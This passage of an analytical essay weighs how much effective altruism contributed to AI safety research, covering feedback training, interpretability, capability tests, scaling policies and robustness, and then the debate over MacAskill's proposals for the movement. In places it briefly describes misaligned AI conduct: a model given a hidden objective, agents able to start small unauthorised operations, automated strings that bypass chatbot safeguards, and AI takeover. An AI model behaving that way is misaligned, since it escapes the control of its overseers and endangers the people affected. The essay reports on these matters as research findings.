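The scores work like chess ratings. If two clips have scores A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). People should prefer a clip that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. When people's choices don't match these odds, training adjusts the scores. With about an hour of comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, although nobody had written a reward for backflips.

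At least two of the paper's six authors had close EA ties. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) discloses that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. The paper came out three months after the $30 million grant, but the grant can hardly have caused it, because Christiano had been writing about the approach since 2015. Three other authors worked at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who was worried about AI before effective altruism existed.

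The basic idea was older than the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who cite a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings. They say their algorithm follows the same approach as work from 2012 and 2014 by the computer scientist Riad Akrour and his co-authors. Those earlier experiments involved systems with four degrees of freedom, while the 2017 robots had dozens. Christiano and colleagues present this scaling up as their main contribution.

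Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could move on to harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work humans can't easily check. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, built up a team at OpenAI that applied the method to language models in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made it famous.

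Christiano thinks somebody would have developed the method sooner or later, and that the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT would likely have found it or something equally good. A critic on the Alignment Forum replied that no other company focused on making AI more capable had built a version before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic and DeepMind both had one, but many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI, and DeepMind's version came from a team that by then included Irving. The critic has the better evidence, since the method first spread through a small group of people as they changed employers.

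But if that group sped up the method, it also sped up the products that depend on it. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought it closer by 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to the training method. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good sample conversations would have done about as well.

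Leading AI companies still use the method in 2026, often with another AI model doing much of the judging. Alignment training is the third-largest subfield of safety papers at large conferences. An engineer can use the method to make a chatbot more polite without any interest in the problems that motivated Christiano.

### Interpretability of neural networks

Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a neural network to find out how it arrives at its answers. For example, a language model that reads "ABABA" will probably predict B next. Researchers at Anthropic traced this to parts of the network that locate earlier appearances of the current letter and identify what followed it.

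Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of reverse engineering and first used it publicly in 2020, when he was at OpenAI. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), he wanted to distinguish it from the most popular method for image models, which highlights the pixels that most affect an answer. Olah's tie to EA was fairly loose. He went to an EA conference in 2015 while working at Google, and then helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

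Researchers in language processing were already doing similar work. By 2016 they were publishing studies of how neural models represent grammar. They started a workshop in 2018 that became one of the most popular at their conferences, and interpretability got its own track at a main conference in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from this community, consider Olah's approach new for images, but they think his group's work on language models, which began in 2021, continued what others had been doing for years.

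In activation patching, researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one run into another and see how the answer changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers and language-processing academics had little contact at first. Until mid-2023, the mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in alignment opposed publishing at all because they feared it would help build more dangerous AI. This isolation helps explain why the academics complain that mechanistic researchers rediscovered existing methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the mechanistic researchers responded that detailed accounts of a model's mechanisms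 gave deeper insight into its behaviour.

Saphra and Wiegreffe share the complaint, but they credit the newcomers with the subject's new popularity and much of its growth. They cite millions of dollars in grants from EA charities and describe MATS as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. Many language-processing researchers have started calling their own work "mechanistic", partly because students and funders look for the word. Interpretability is now the largest subfield of safety papers at major conferences, and both communities contribute to it.

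### Whether safety researchers sped up interpretability

People on the EA Forum argued about this in 2026, after a former journalist who now works at Coefficient Giving wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss AI risk in 2015. He cited Olah, whom he credited with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, as someone whose unusual career bet had worked out.

One sceptical commenter replied that AI companies would have done this research anyway, because customers don't want a black box. The commenter also doubted that the work had achieved much, since researchers seemed far from understanding more than a few components of a model at a time.

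In the first replies, defenders cited an experiment as evidence of what interpretability had achieved. Researchers had trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it questions failed. The sceptic found the experiment artificial and compared it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish.

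Another participant pointed out that this missed half of the sceptic's question, which was whether the safety community had made interpretability start earlier or grow faster. A defender then offered a rough count of citations to recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ranked ahead of OpenAI, with other companies far behind, and the order resembled an outside rating of the companies' safety efforts.

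This is useful evidence against the sceptic's argument about customers. All these companies have customers, so if customer demand for transparency were enough, the others should be doing more. But the count came from a simple search, and the person who made it expected disagreement over which papers to include. Companies that do a lot of basic research would also tend to have high counts, whatever their views on safety.

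Academics in natural language processing were studying how language models work internally before Olah's group did. Neither AI risk nor commercial demand had much to do with that work, so interpretability would have started without the safety community. The movement's defenders have a stronger case that it helped the field grow, because Saphra and Wiegreffe gave the newcomers much of the credit despite having reason to resent them. Some of that growth probably came from ChatGPT, though, which drew people into every kind of research on language models.

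### Tests for dangerous capabilities

To design a test for a dangerous capability, researchers start with a story about how an AI system could cause serious harm and work back to something they can measure. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, explained the steps in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). For example, a model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would have to find machines, perhaps by paying criminals for servers. Testers can't let a model deal with real criminals, so they set it a legal task that needs similar skills. They then design shorter, cheaper tasks that they can repeat many times.

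Ordinary benchmarks are usually a fixed set of questions, and often aren't designed to test for a particular danger. Barnes thought academics also tended to pick questions that were easy to collect, so models would master the benchmark before they could do the real work.

This idea had close EA ties from the start. Barnes came to effective altruism around 2014 through GiveWell and Giving What We Can, according to the notes to her talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023). She gave the talk at an EA conference and presented such tests as a promising way to reduce existential risk. Her team began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $265,000 and then $1.25 million, both in 2022 according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. The larger grant was for general support, so it isn't clear how much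 of it paid for tests.

Many other people were close to the idea by 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) argued that developers should test models for skills such as hacking and manipulation. Its 21 authors included Christiano, Bengio and Jade Leung, as well as researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI soon ran a large test, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. In it, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to biological threats, some with only the internet and others with GPT-4 as well. Computer security firms had also spent decades attacking their clients' systems to find weaknesses.

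Barnes told Filan she was surprised that ordinary scientists didn't do more of this work. She suggested one reason is that making a good test is tedious, because somebody has to organise large numbers of people and check the tasks for silly mistakes, while academics get much of the credit for publishing even a flawed test. Her group could also get money to pay people for this more easily than academics can. EA funding therefore probably helped by paying for the tedious work as well as by supporting people who had the idea.

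METR's tests have become much more demanding as models have improved. Barnes's team found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, December 2023) tested simple AI agents on 12 tasks that involved acquiring resources, copying themselves or adapting to obstacles. The agents could complete only the easiest. By early 2026, when METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation inside a company, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

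Governments and companies now run such tests too. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes one that the American and British institutes ran jointly in 2024.

METR's funding has also spread beyond effective altruism. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), its first very large sum, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR now lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, alongside EA-linked funders such as Longview.

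### Policies that tie safeguards to capabilities

Companies can use the results of these tests in "if-then" policies that set out when they need stronger safeguards. If a model becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, for instance, the company must have better security and filters in place before it releases the model, or perhaps before it trains a stronger one. Supporters hoped that companies would prepare the safeguards early, because otherwise they would have to stop.

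In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to companies. Karnofsky and METR both had close EA ties, as did Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy. Anthropic's first policy is dated 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general description of the idea, so the dates alone give the misleading impression that the idea came from Anthropic.

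*Safety standards*, a similar proposal that circulated on LessWrong, would have had a national regulator set the conditions. For example, a company whose model could copy itself would have to spend at least 5% of the training costs on security audits before deploying it. The proposal compares this to the safety tests that drugs must pass. Anthropic borrowed its system of safety levels from American laboratories, which take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. The parts of the idea were therefore familiar from other fields, and the new step was persuading AI companies to apply them to themselves.

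The idea spread quickly. OpenAI published a similar safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Company lawyers and officials with no EA ties now do much of the work on these frameworks.

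Anthropic has since weakened the "then" part of its if-then commitment. The February 2026 rewrite of its policy, largely Karnofsky's work, dropped the promise about training stronger models. One reason was the fear of leaving the lead to careless competitors. Anthropic also argued, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be very expensive.

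Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's post found this hard to reconcile with his earlier report, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on published risk reports and outside reviewers. Effective altruists can fairly claim much of the credit for getting companies to write these policies down, but it is less clear how much that achievement matters if a company can remove its strictest promise when it becomes inconvenient.

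### Adversarial robustness

Researchers who study adversarial robustness try to make AI systems work properly even when someone feeds them misleading inputs. In a famous example from 2014, Google researchers started with a photograph of a panda that a neural network had identified correctly. They added a pattern too faint for people to see, and the network then labeled the animal a gibbon with almost complete confidence.

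Research on fooling learning systems came from computer security and ordinary machine learning. In the mid-2000s, researchers were studying how spammers could reword messages to get past filters that learn from examples. In 2013 two groups separately published ways to fool learning systems with small changes to their inputs. One was centred on the University of Cagliari in Italy, and the other included researchers from Google and New York University. Neither group seems to have had any EA ties. They had practical reasons to study the problem, because criminals were already trying to evade spam filters and malware detectors.

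Effective altruists took up the subject later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed it in 2016, and by 2021 Open Philanthropy was funding work on it at universities including Berkeley and MIT. In 2023 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found a way to automatically generate strings of odd-looking text that bypassed chatbots' safeguards. Attacks on chatbots now make up a large part of published safety research, and academics, companies and governments all study them.

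This history shows that an important part of AI safety could grow without the movement. That part had some advantages that research on future systems lacked: anyone with a computer could try an attack, the results were easy to measure, and people already wanted the defences. Tests of whether AI could copy itself had none of these advantages in 2022, when models were too weak to do so. One would expect effective altruists to make the most difference in that kind of work.

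### The limits of tracing credit

The table gives rough guesses at how much later the field would have got each idea if people with EA ties had not worked on it.

| Idea | EA ties of those who proposed it | Closest work by others | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Close for Christiano and Amodei | Academic work on learning from rankings | Two to four years for research, less for products |
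| Interpretability | Loose for Olah | Language processing since 2016 | Little for the start, but slower growth |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Close | Security testing | One or two years |
| Capability-linked policies | Close | Laboratory safety levels, drug regulation | One or two years |
| Adversarial robustness | None known | Most of the field | None |

The guesses could easily be wrong, partly because several people can deserve credit for the same result. Suppose Lena, the robotics researcher, trains her robot by comparing clips of its behaviour and cites the 2017 paper. Without Christiano, the project behind that paper might not have happened that year. But Christiano says that Amodei persuaded him to use real human judges instead of simulated ones, and the method of asking them for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by other researchers. If each of these people claimed credit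 for everything that wouldn't have happened without them, the total would be far more than one paper. The same problem arises with the paper by Shevlane and 20 co-authors.

Independent discoveries are a better guide to what would have happened otherwise. Two groups used activation patching on neural networks in 2020, so the field would probably have lost little time if one of them hadn't. But historians can't count the people who would have had an idea a year later if somebody else hadn't published it first, so the delays in the table are more likely to be too long than too short.

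The choice of ideas also favours effective altruism, because the four with EA ties all succeeded, and AI control would be another success. A fair test would include failures. Agent foundations has attracted hardly anyone from outside its original circle. Christiano expected that having models debate each other, or break questions into smaller parts, would start to work with fairly small language models, and later said he had been wrong by a factor of about 100 in size. If people with EA ties tried 40 ideas and four succeeded, while others tried 400 and 40 succeeded, both groups had the same success rate. Nobody appears to have listed the failures alongside the successes. Such a list could start with the proposals that funders received in 2016 and follow each one to the present.

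A tie to the movement doesn't show that the movement caused the idea. Someone who shared a house with Karnofsky didn't necessarily choose a research topic by comparing causes. The researchers could also have influenced effective altruism, since Christiano and Amodei were advising Open Philanthropy on AI while it was deciding what to fund. By 2021 Christiano was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (Filan 2021), but that institute is older than effective altruism. Barnes is the clearest case of the movement coming first, because she found it through charities that had little to do with AI and only later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

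## The dispute over what effective altruism still adds

Effective altruists helped start several lines of AI safety research, but the field may no longer need them. William MacAskill argued against that view in an October 2025 essay based on a memo for a meeting of people who work on building the movement. The essay drew dozens of comments, some from people who had spent years in AI safety.

### Three views of the movement's future

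MacAskill described two attitudes he had met among people close to EA. Some, mostly people in AI safety and governance, saw it as a "legacy movement" that had done its work and could fade away. Others wanted EA to go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed that EA instead make it a major mission to help the world through the arrival of AGI, including problems that AI safety doesn't normally cover.

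The case for letting EA fade is a good one, partly because a senator can support compulsory safety tests without having any opinion on EA's other causes, such as malaria nets. MacAskill described supporters of this view as saying that EA showed them how important AI would be about ten years before everyone else noticed, and that they can now simply work on the problem. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the EA Forum, describes many former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the essay, they do so because they want organisations, recruits and political alliances on a scale that doesn't fit with attachment to a niche ideology.

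The movement is still growing. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that new Giving What We Can pledges fell from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023 but were growing again by 20% to 30% a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism's main measures of the community were growing by about 20% a year. But this growth doesn't refute the legacy view that AI safety can do without the movement.

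Going back to the older causes would have much the same effect on AI safety, because effective altruists would leave most of the subject to others. Barnes had proposed something similar in 2023. MacAskill replied that advanced AI will change the older causes too, so someone who works on global poverty, for example, should now be asking how poor people can share in the gains from AI. He also suspected that some people use the phrase "principles-first" EA as cover for keeping their existing causes. David Reinstein asked if there was a prominent example, and the essay doesn't give one.

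MacAskill's own list of neglected problems includes:

- AI character: how AI systems should behave, for example when a user asks for help in seizing power
- AI welfare and rights: what people would owe to AI systems that might be conscious
- AI-enabled coups: a small group using AI to take over a country
- Gradual disempowerment: people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their work and decisions, without any sudden takeover
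- Persuasion: AI that distorts what people believe

He suggested that perhaps 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on problems outside the movement's usual causes, rising to 30% or more over time.

### The argument for a distinctive role

MacAskill's argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI raises very important problems that work on AI safety and biological risks leaves out.
2. Few people work on these problems, and ordinary pay and status won't attract many more.
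3. Progress on them depends on certain traits, such as seeking the truth, paying attention to scale and changing one's mind quickly.
4. Effective altruists have these traits unusually often.

If all four are true, an effective altruist who takes up one of these problems adds something that would otherwise be missing. MacAskill thinks such people would generally do more good than additional technical safety researchers.

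People who expect AI to take over can object to the first step that if humans lose control, it hardly matters how well they would have treated conscious machines. The philosopher Toby Ord replied with an example in which there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value in some other way. The chance of a very good future is then 10% × 10%, or 1%. Removing one of the dangers would raise it to 10%. Halving both would raise it to 55% × 55%, or about 30%, and would probably be easier.

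The result depends on both dangers being very large. MacAskill considered someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% but expects other problems to reduce the future's value by only half. Removing the takeover risk would raise the expected value of the future from 5% of its potential to 50%, while halving both dangers would raise it to only 41%. He still preferred to work on both, since halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

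RobertM, a commenter who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had a different doubt. RobertM expects that once AI is superintelligent, humans will no longer make the decisions, whether the outcome is good or bad, so work on preserving democracy would matter little by then. Ord's arithmetic can't resolve this doubt, because it assumes that people who avoid a takeover can still affect what happens afterwards.

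The evidence that these problems are neglected is thin. MacAskill gives no headcounts, though he compares their current state to that of AI takeover in about 2014, when hardly anyone worked on it. Some support came from a comment by Eli Rose, whose team at Open Philanthropy was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for. This suggests that the areas lack people more than money. But RobertM pointed out that many of them already had at least a few people working on them, who called their work AI safety. How neglected the areas look therefore depends partly on what counts as AI safety.

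One example of the thinking MacAskill has in mind is his proposal that people should offer deals to AI systems that don't share human goals (Wiblin, 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*). Suppose such a system has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth $1 quadrillion. If it values every dollar equally, only an offer of more than $500 trillion would persuade it not to try. If its developers had trained it to be risk averse, so that it preferred a modest certain sum to a gamble on an enormous one, a far smaller offer might be enough. The developers would also have to make the promise believable, since an AI system can't sue and might suspect that the offer is a test.

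Few officials or company lawyers would suggest paying an AI system not to rebel. But economists have studied risk aversion and credible promises for decades, and some might reach the same idea if they were paid to think about AI. The example shows that this kind of thinking can produce unusual proposals, but not that only effective altruists can do it.

The best attempt to compare EA with the alternatives is Koehler's (2025) memo, *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, argued that making AI go well needs people who keep reconsidering their plans and think in openly moral terms, partly to resist the pull of money and power. She thought the rationalists were flexible and original but less focused on doing good, and that the rest of the AI safety community was better at concrete work than at rethinking its aims. She admitted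 that she didn't know the other groups well. One critic replied that EA's work on AI safety had become a talent programme for Anthropic, which, if true, would suggest that EA has not resisted money and power well.

MacAskill's description of the movement also makes his fourth step harder to believe. He wrote that since the collapse of FTX, EA had worried too much about its reputation and too little about what is true. He found its online discussion stale and thought very few people were still looking for new causes. Such a movement doesn't seem unusually devoted to the truth. MacAskill believes that effective altruists still do a lot of good analysis in private documents and conversations, but outsiders can't check that.

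### Caleb Parikh's list

MacAskill added a point others had pressed on him, that effective altruists also do much better work than other people within AI safety itself. Many of his examples were too sensitive to share, so he quoted Caleb Parikh's list of 13 influential people trying to make AGI go well. The list includes Beth Barnes, Holden Karnofsky, Rohin Shah, Eliezer Yudkowsky, David Dalrymple, and Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

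However, Parikh chose people who had posted or commented on the EA Forum and whom he considered at least "EA-adjacent". Nobody without such a tie could have been on the list, so it can't show that influential people usually have one. Some of the ties are also loose. Yudkowsky was working on AI years before effective altruism existed. Someone else could list Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Shane Legg and Ian Hogarth, none of whom is known to have come to AI safety through effective altruism.

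Even a complete list of influential people could be misleading. Suppose a field starts with 100 people, 90 of them effective altruists, and another 1,000 join later, 200 of them effective altruists. One in five of the early people becomes influential, because they had more time and less competition, compared with one in 100 of the later people. Suppose also that effective altruists are no better at the work than anyone else.

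| Group (invented numbers) | People | Influential people |
|---|---|---|
| Early effective altruists | 90 | 18 |
| Other early people | 10 | 2 |
| Later effective altruists | 200 | 2 |
| Other later people | 800 | 8 |
| Total | 1,100 | 30 |

Effective altruists make up 26% of this field but two-thirds of its influential people. They are more than five times as likely as the others to be influential, but among people who joined at the same time, the two groups are equally likely to be. The field has 20 influential effective altruists, more than enough to fill a list of 13.

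The real field also began with a high share of people with EA ties and later grew mostly from elsewhere, so some of this effect is almost certainly present. Parikh's list therefore supports the legacy view, which credits EA with bringing people in early, at least as well as it supports the claim that effective altruists still do better work. Parikh allowed that EA might once have attracted such people and since lost the ability. He also noted that some effective altruists are making the risks from AI worse, and a fair count would have to include them.

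Another commenter criticized Parikh for judging whose work matters by his own view of the most valuable areas. If EA funders and career advisers choose a few small subjects as the most important and steer people into them, most people in those subjects will have EA ties, however good their work is.

A better test would compare people with and without EA ties who entered the field in the same year and had similar training. Judges who don't know their backgrounds would rate their work. MATS could do something close to this, because it already collects mentors' ratings of its fellows and could ask the fellows about their EA ties. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

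MacAskill's individual examples are more persuasive than the list. He argues that the most valuable work comes from seeing something important that almost nobody is doing, and cites control as an example. Redwood's work on control is a case of people with EA ties finding such a gap, but one case isn't enough to tell whether they do so more often than other researchers.

### Whether effective altruists suit these problems

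Several commenters agreed that the problems were important but doubted that effective altruists were the right people to work on them. Benjamin M. pointed out that AI ethicists and others outside the movement had worked on some of them first, such as AI and democracy. MacAskill could reply that even a crowded subject can contain neglected questions, such as how to prevent an AI-enabled coup. That is plausible, but effective altruists would have to read the ethicists' work to know which questions are neglected. Most safety papers never mention ethics, which suggests that effective altruists may not be reading that work.

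Raymond D, who works on gradual disempowerment and some of the other problems, worried about how newcomers would frame them. Effective altruists tend to be consequentialists and to think about individuals, which Raymond D thought could hide questions about how AI will change culture or how power might move from people to larger structures. For instance, someone who counts how many people a chatbot has misled could miss a change in how a whole society argues. Raymond D would not want to press a button that doubled the number of people in these areas by adding consequentialists.

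In the 2026 interview, MacAskill said he wanted "lots of different voices" on AI character, which partly meets this objection. But the problem is worst when a subject is new. If 20 people work on something and 20 like-minded newcomers arrive, they can shape its vocabulary and first research programmes before anyone else joins.

The commenter cb thought effective altruists overrate speculative, philosophical work because the kind of person who joins the movement enjoys it, and admitted to being one. Such work offers few mentors and little feedback, so a newcomer could easily achieve nothing or push a young field in a bad direction. The people best suited to it would also be good at ordinary AI safety research, where they might do more.

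MacAskill had already conceded part of this. He expected most people to follow other careers at first and move into these areas once there were organisations to join. cb similarly planned to keep these areas in mind as an option to switch to in three or four years. But if AI advances as quickly as MacAskill expects, people who wait that long may miss the period when the work is most useful.

### Wei Dai's objections

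Wei Dai, who researched cryptography early in his career, made the most serious criticism. He sees strong altruism as a sign of philosophical overconfidence, because it means acting on one contested view of ethics as if it were settled. He made an exception for people like MacAskill who discuss their doubts openly. Such overconfidence may be harmless or even helpful in many causes, but it could do a lot of harm in work that depends on philosophical progress, such as finding out whether AI systems are conscious.

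MacAskill replied that he didn't want EA to be the only centre for this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it. He asked whether it had been bad that effective altruists and rationalists did nearly all the early work on AI alignment. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that some work is better than none, and Dai had given a reason to doubt that. Dai thinks people may be unable to solve some of these problems without pausing AI development for decades. A movement devoted to solving them would include people whose income and status came to depend on having promising solutions, and those people might make it harder to agree on a pause.

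The two then disagreed about how much a pause would help. MacAskill thought extra time brings quickly diminishing returns. In his view, stretching the most rapid period of AI progress from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. Dai replied that this may not hold if people have to solve several problems and failing at any one of them would ruin the outcome. He illustrated this with a formula for the chance of success after a pause of length x:

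1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If x is in years and a good future requires solving four such problems, independently of each other, the chances are as follows.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds only half as much as the first if there is a single problem, but slightly more than the first if there are four (27 percentage points compared with 25). In that case, a long pause would be very worthwhile, and people who wrongly thought it unnecessary could do great damage.

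The formula is only an illustration, and nobody knows how many such problems there are or whether a good future requires solving them all. Dai added that his worry about overconfidence didn't depend on the formula. His argument is stronger on one point, because MacAskill's reply about early alignment research doesn't address the danger that people will defend bad solutions.

MacAskill had said he favoured a pause once AI reaches human level. In April 2026, Michael Dickens responded to the exchange by asking why preparing for one was not a top priority, since a pause would take international agreements, clear limits and a way of tracking AI chips. He concluded that preparation probably should be a top priority by MacAskill's own reasoning about neglected problems.

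### Choosing between research directions

Effective altruists could also contribute by comparing research directions within AI safety, much as they compare causes. The commenter spra argued that many people compare causes, decide to work on AI safety, and then stop comparing. For example, spra said Google DeepMind and Anthropic still put a lot of money and effort into mechanistic interpretability despite serious doubts about whether it will reduce existential risk. In spra's view, even a crude look at scale, tractability and neglectedness would help.

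Such a comparison might start from Silva and Oduro's counts of 761 conference papers on interpretability and two on control. One more paper would increase the literature on interpretability by 0.13% and the literature on control by 50%. If doubling either literature would reduce the danger by the same amount, an extra paper on control would do about 380 times as much good as one on interpretability.

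That figure is far too high, because much of the work on control appears outside these conferences. If the true number of control papers were 50, the ratio would fall to about 15. Interpretability might also be more tractable, or support other kinds of safety research. But a funder who had done this calculation would at least want a reason for the difference before paying for another interpretability project.

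Effective altruists haven't always followed this advice. EA funders and MATS helped interpretability research grow, and Parikh's list includes Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher. If the field does too much of this research, people with EA ties are partly responsible.

They also seem to compare causes less than they used to, which David Moss suggested was one reason the movement's discussions had become less exciting. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied such questions, had closed, although Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, had started up. Moss thought comparing projects within a single cause was useful but often too narrow and technical to produce new ideas.

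Constant comparison also has a drawback. Nick Laing warned against pushing people to the next problem too soon after they have built skills and contacts. Michelle Hutchinson saw much value in choosing one hard goal and pursuing it at full speed. A safety researcher who reconsidered the whole field every year might never finish anything. A few people could compare directions and publish their reasoning for everyone else, and they wouldn't all have to be effective altruists.

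In the 2026 interview, MacAskill reported a related argument from some alignment researchers who had read a draft of his essay. Some safety research deals only with today's models, while the hardest problem is aligning a superintelligence that might recognise any test and reconsider its own values. The researchers told him that people who think about this larger problem add much more than people who treat AI safety as a job. But the number of researchers who said this is unknown, and they may well have been praising their own approach. A person can also think about superintelligence without any tie to EA, as I. J. Good did in 1965.

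### The mindset without the name

In the same interview, Rob Wiblin asked why people working on AI should attach themselves to effective altruism. People associate the name with Bankman-Fried and with unusual causes such as shrimp welfare. Someone who simply wants their children to survive already has enough reason to work on AI risk.

MacAskill answered that he was not defending the name. He thinks women should vote but doesn't call himself a suffragette, and he would be happy for "effective altruist" to become just as outdated. He wants people to care about the truth, take scale seriously and recognise how high the moral stakes are, whatever they call themselves.

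This addresses the reputation problem, but it makes the claim about effective altruists harder to test. Suppose Lena, the robotics researcher, notices that nobody is studying a dangerous way AI systems cheat and decides to work on it. She has shown the mindset MacAskill describes, though she has never joined the movement. If she counts as an effective altruist because of how she thinks, then effective altruists think this way by definition. Rao's idea of an "EA formation" has the same weakness.

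The movement deserves credit for the mindset only if it teaches people to think this way or brings together those who already do. Commenters on Koehler's memo disagreed about which it does. One thought that teaching the concepts achieved little by itself, and that EA's value lay in finding and connecting people who were already inclined to think this way. Another thought EA could strengthen the inclination and spread the ideas. To test whether teaching has an effect, a university could run a lottery for places on an EA course and compare how the winners and losers weigh evidence and scale before and after the course.

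Any advantage effective altruism has in a particular subject might not last long. MacAskill expects the rights and welfare of AI systems to become a mainstream concern within about five years. If he is right, effective altruists who study the subject now will have given it a head start of a few years, which is the same kind of contribution they made to AI safety, according to the legacy view.
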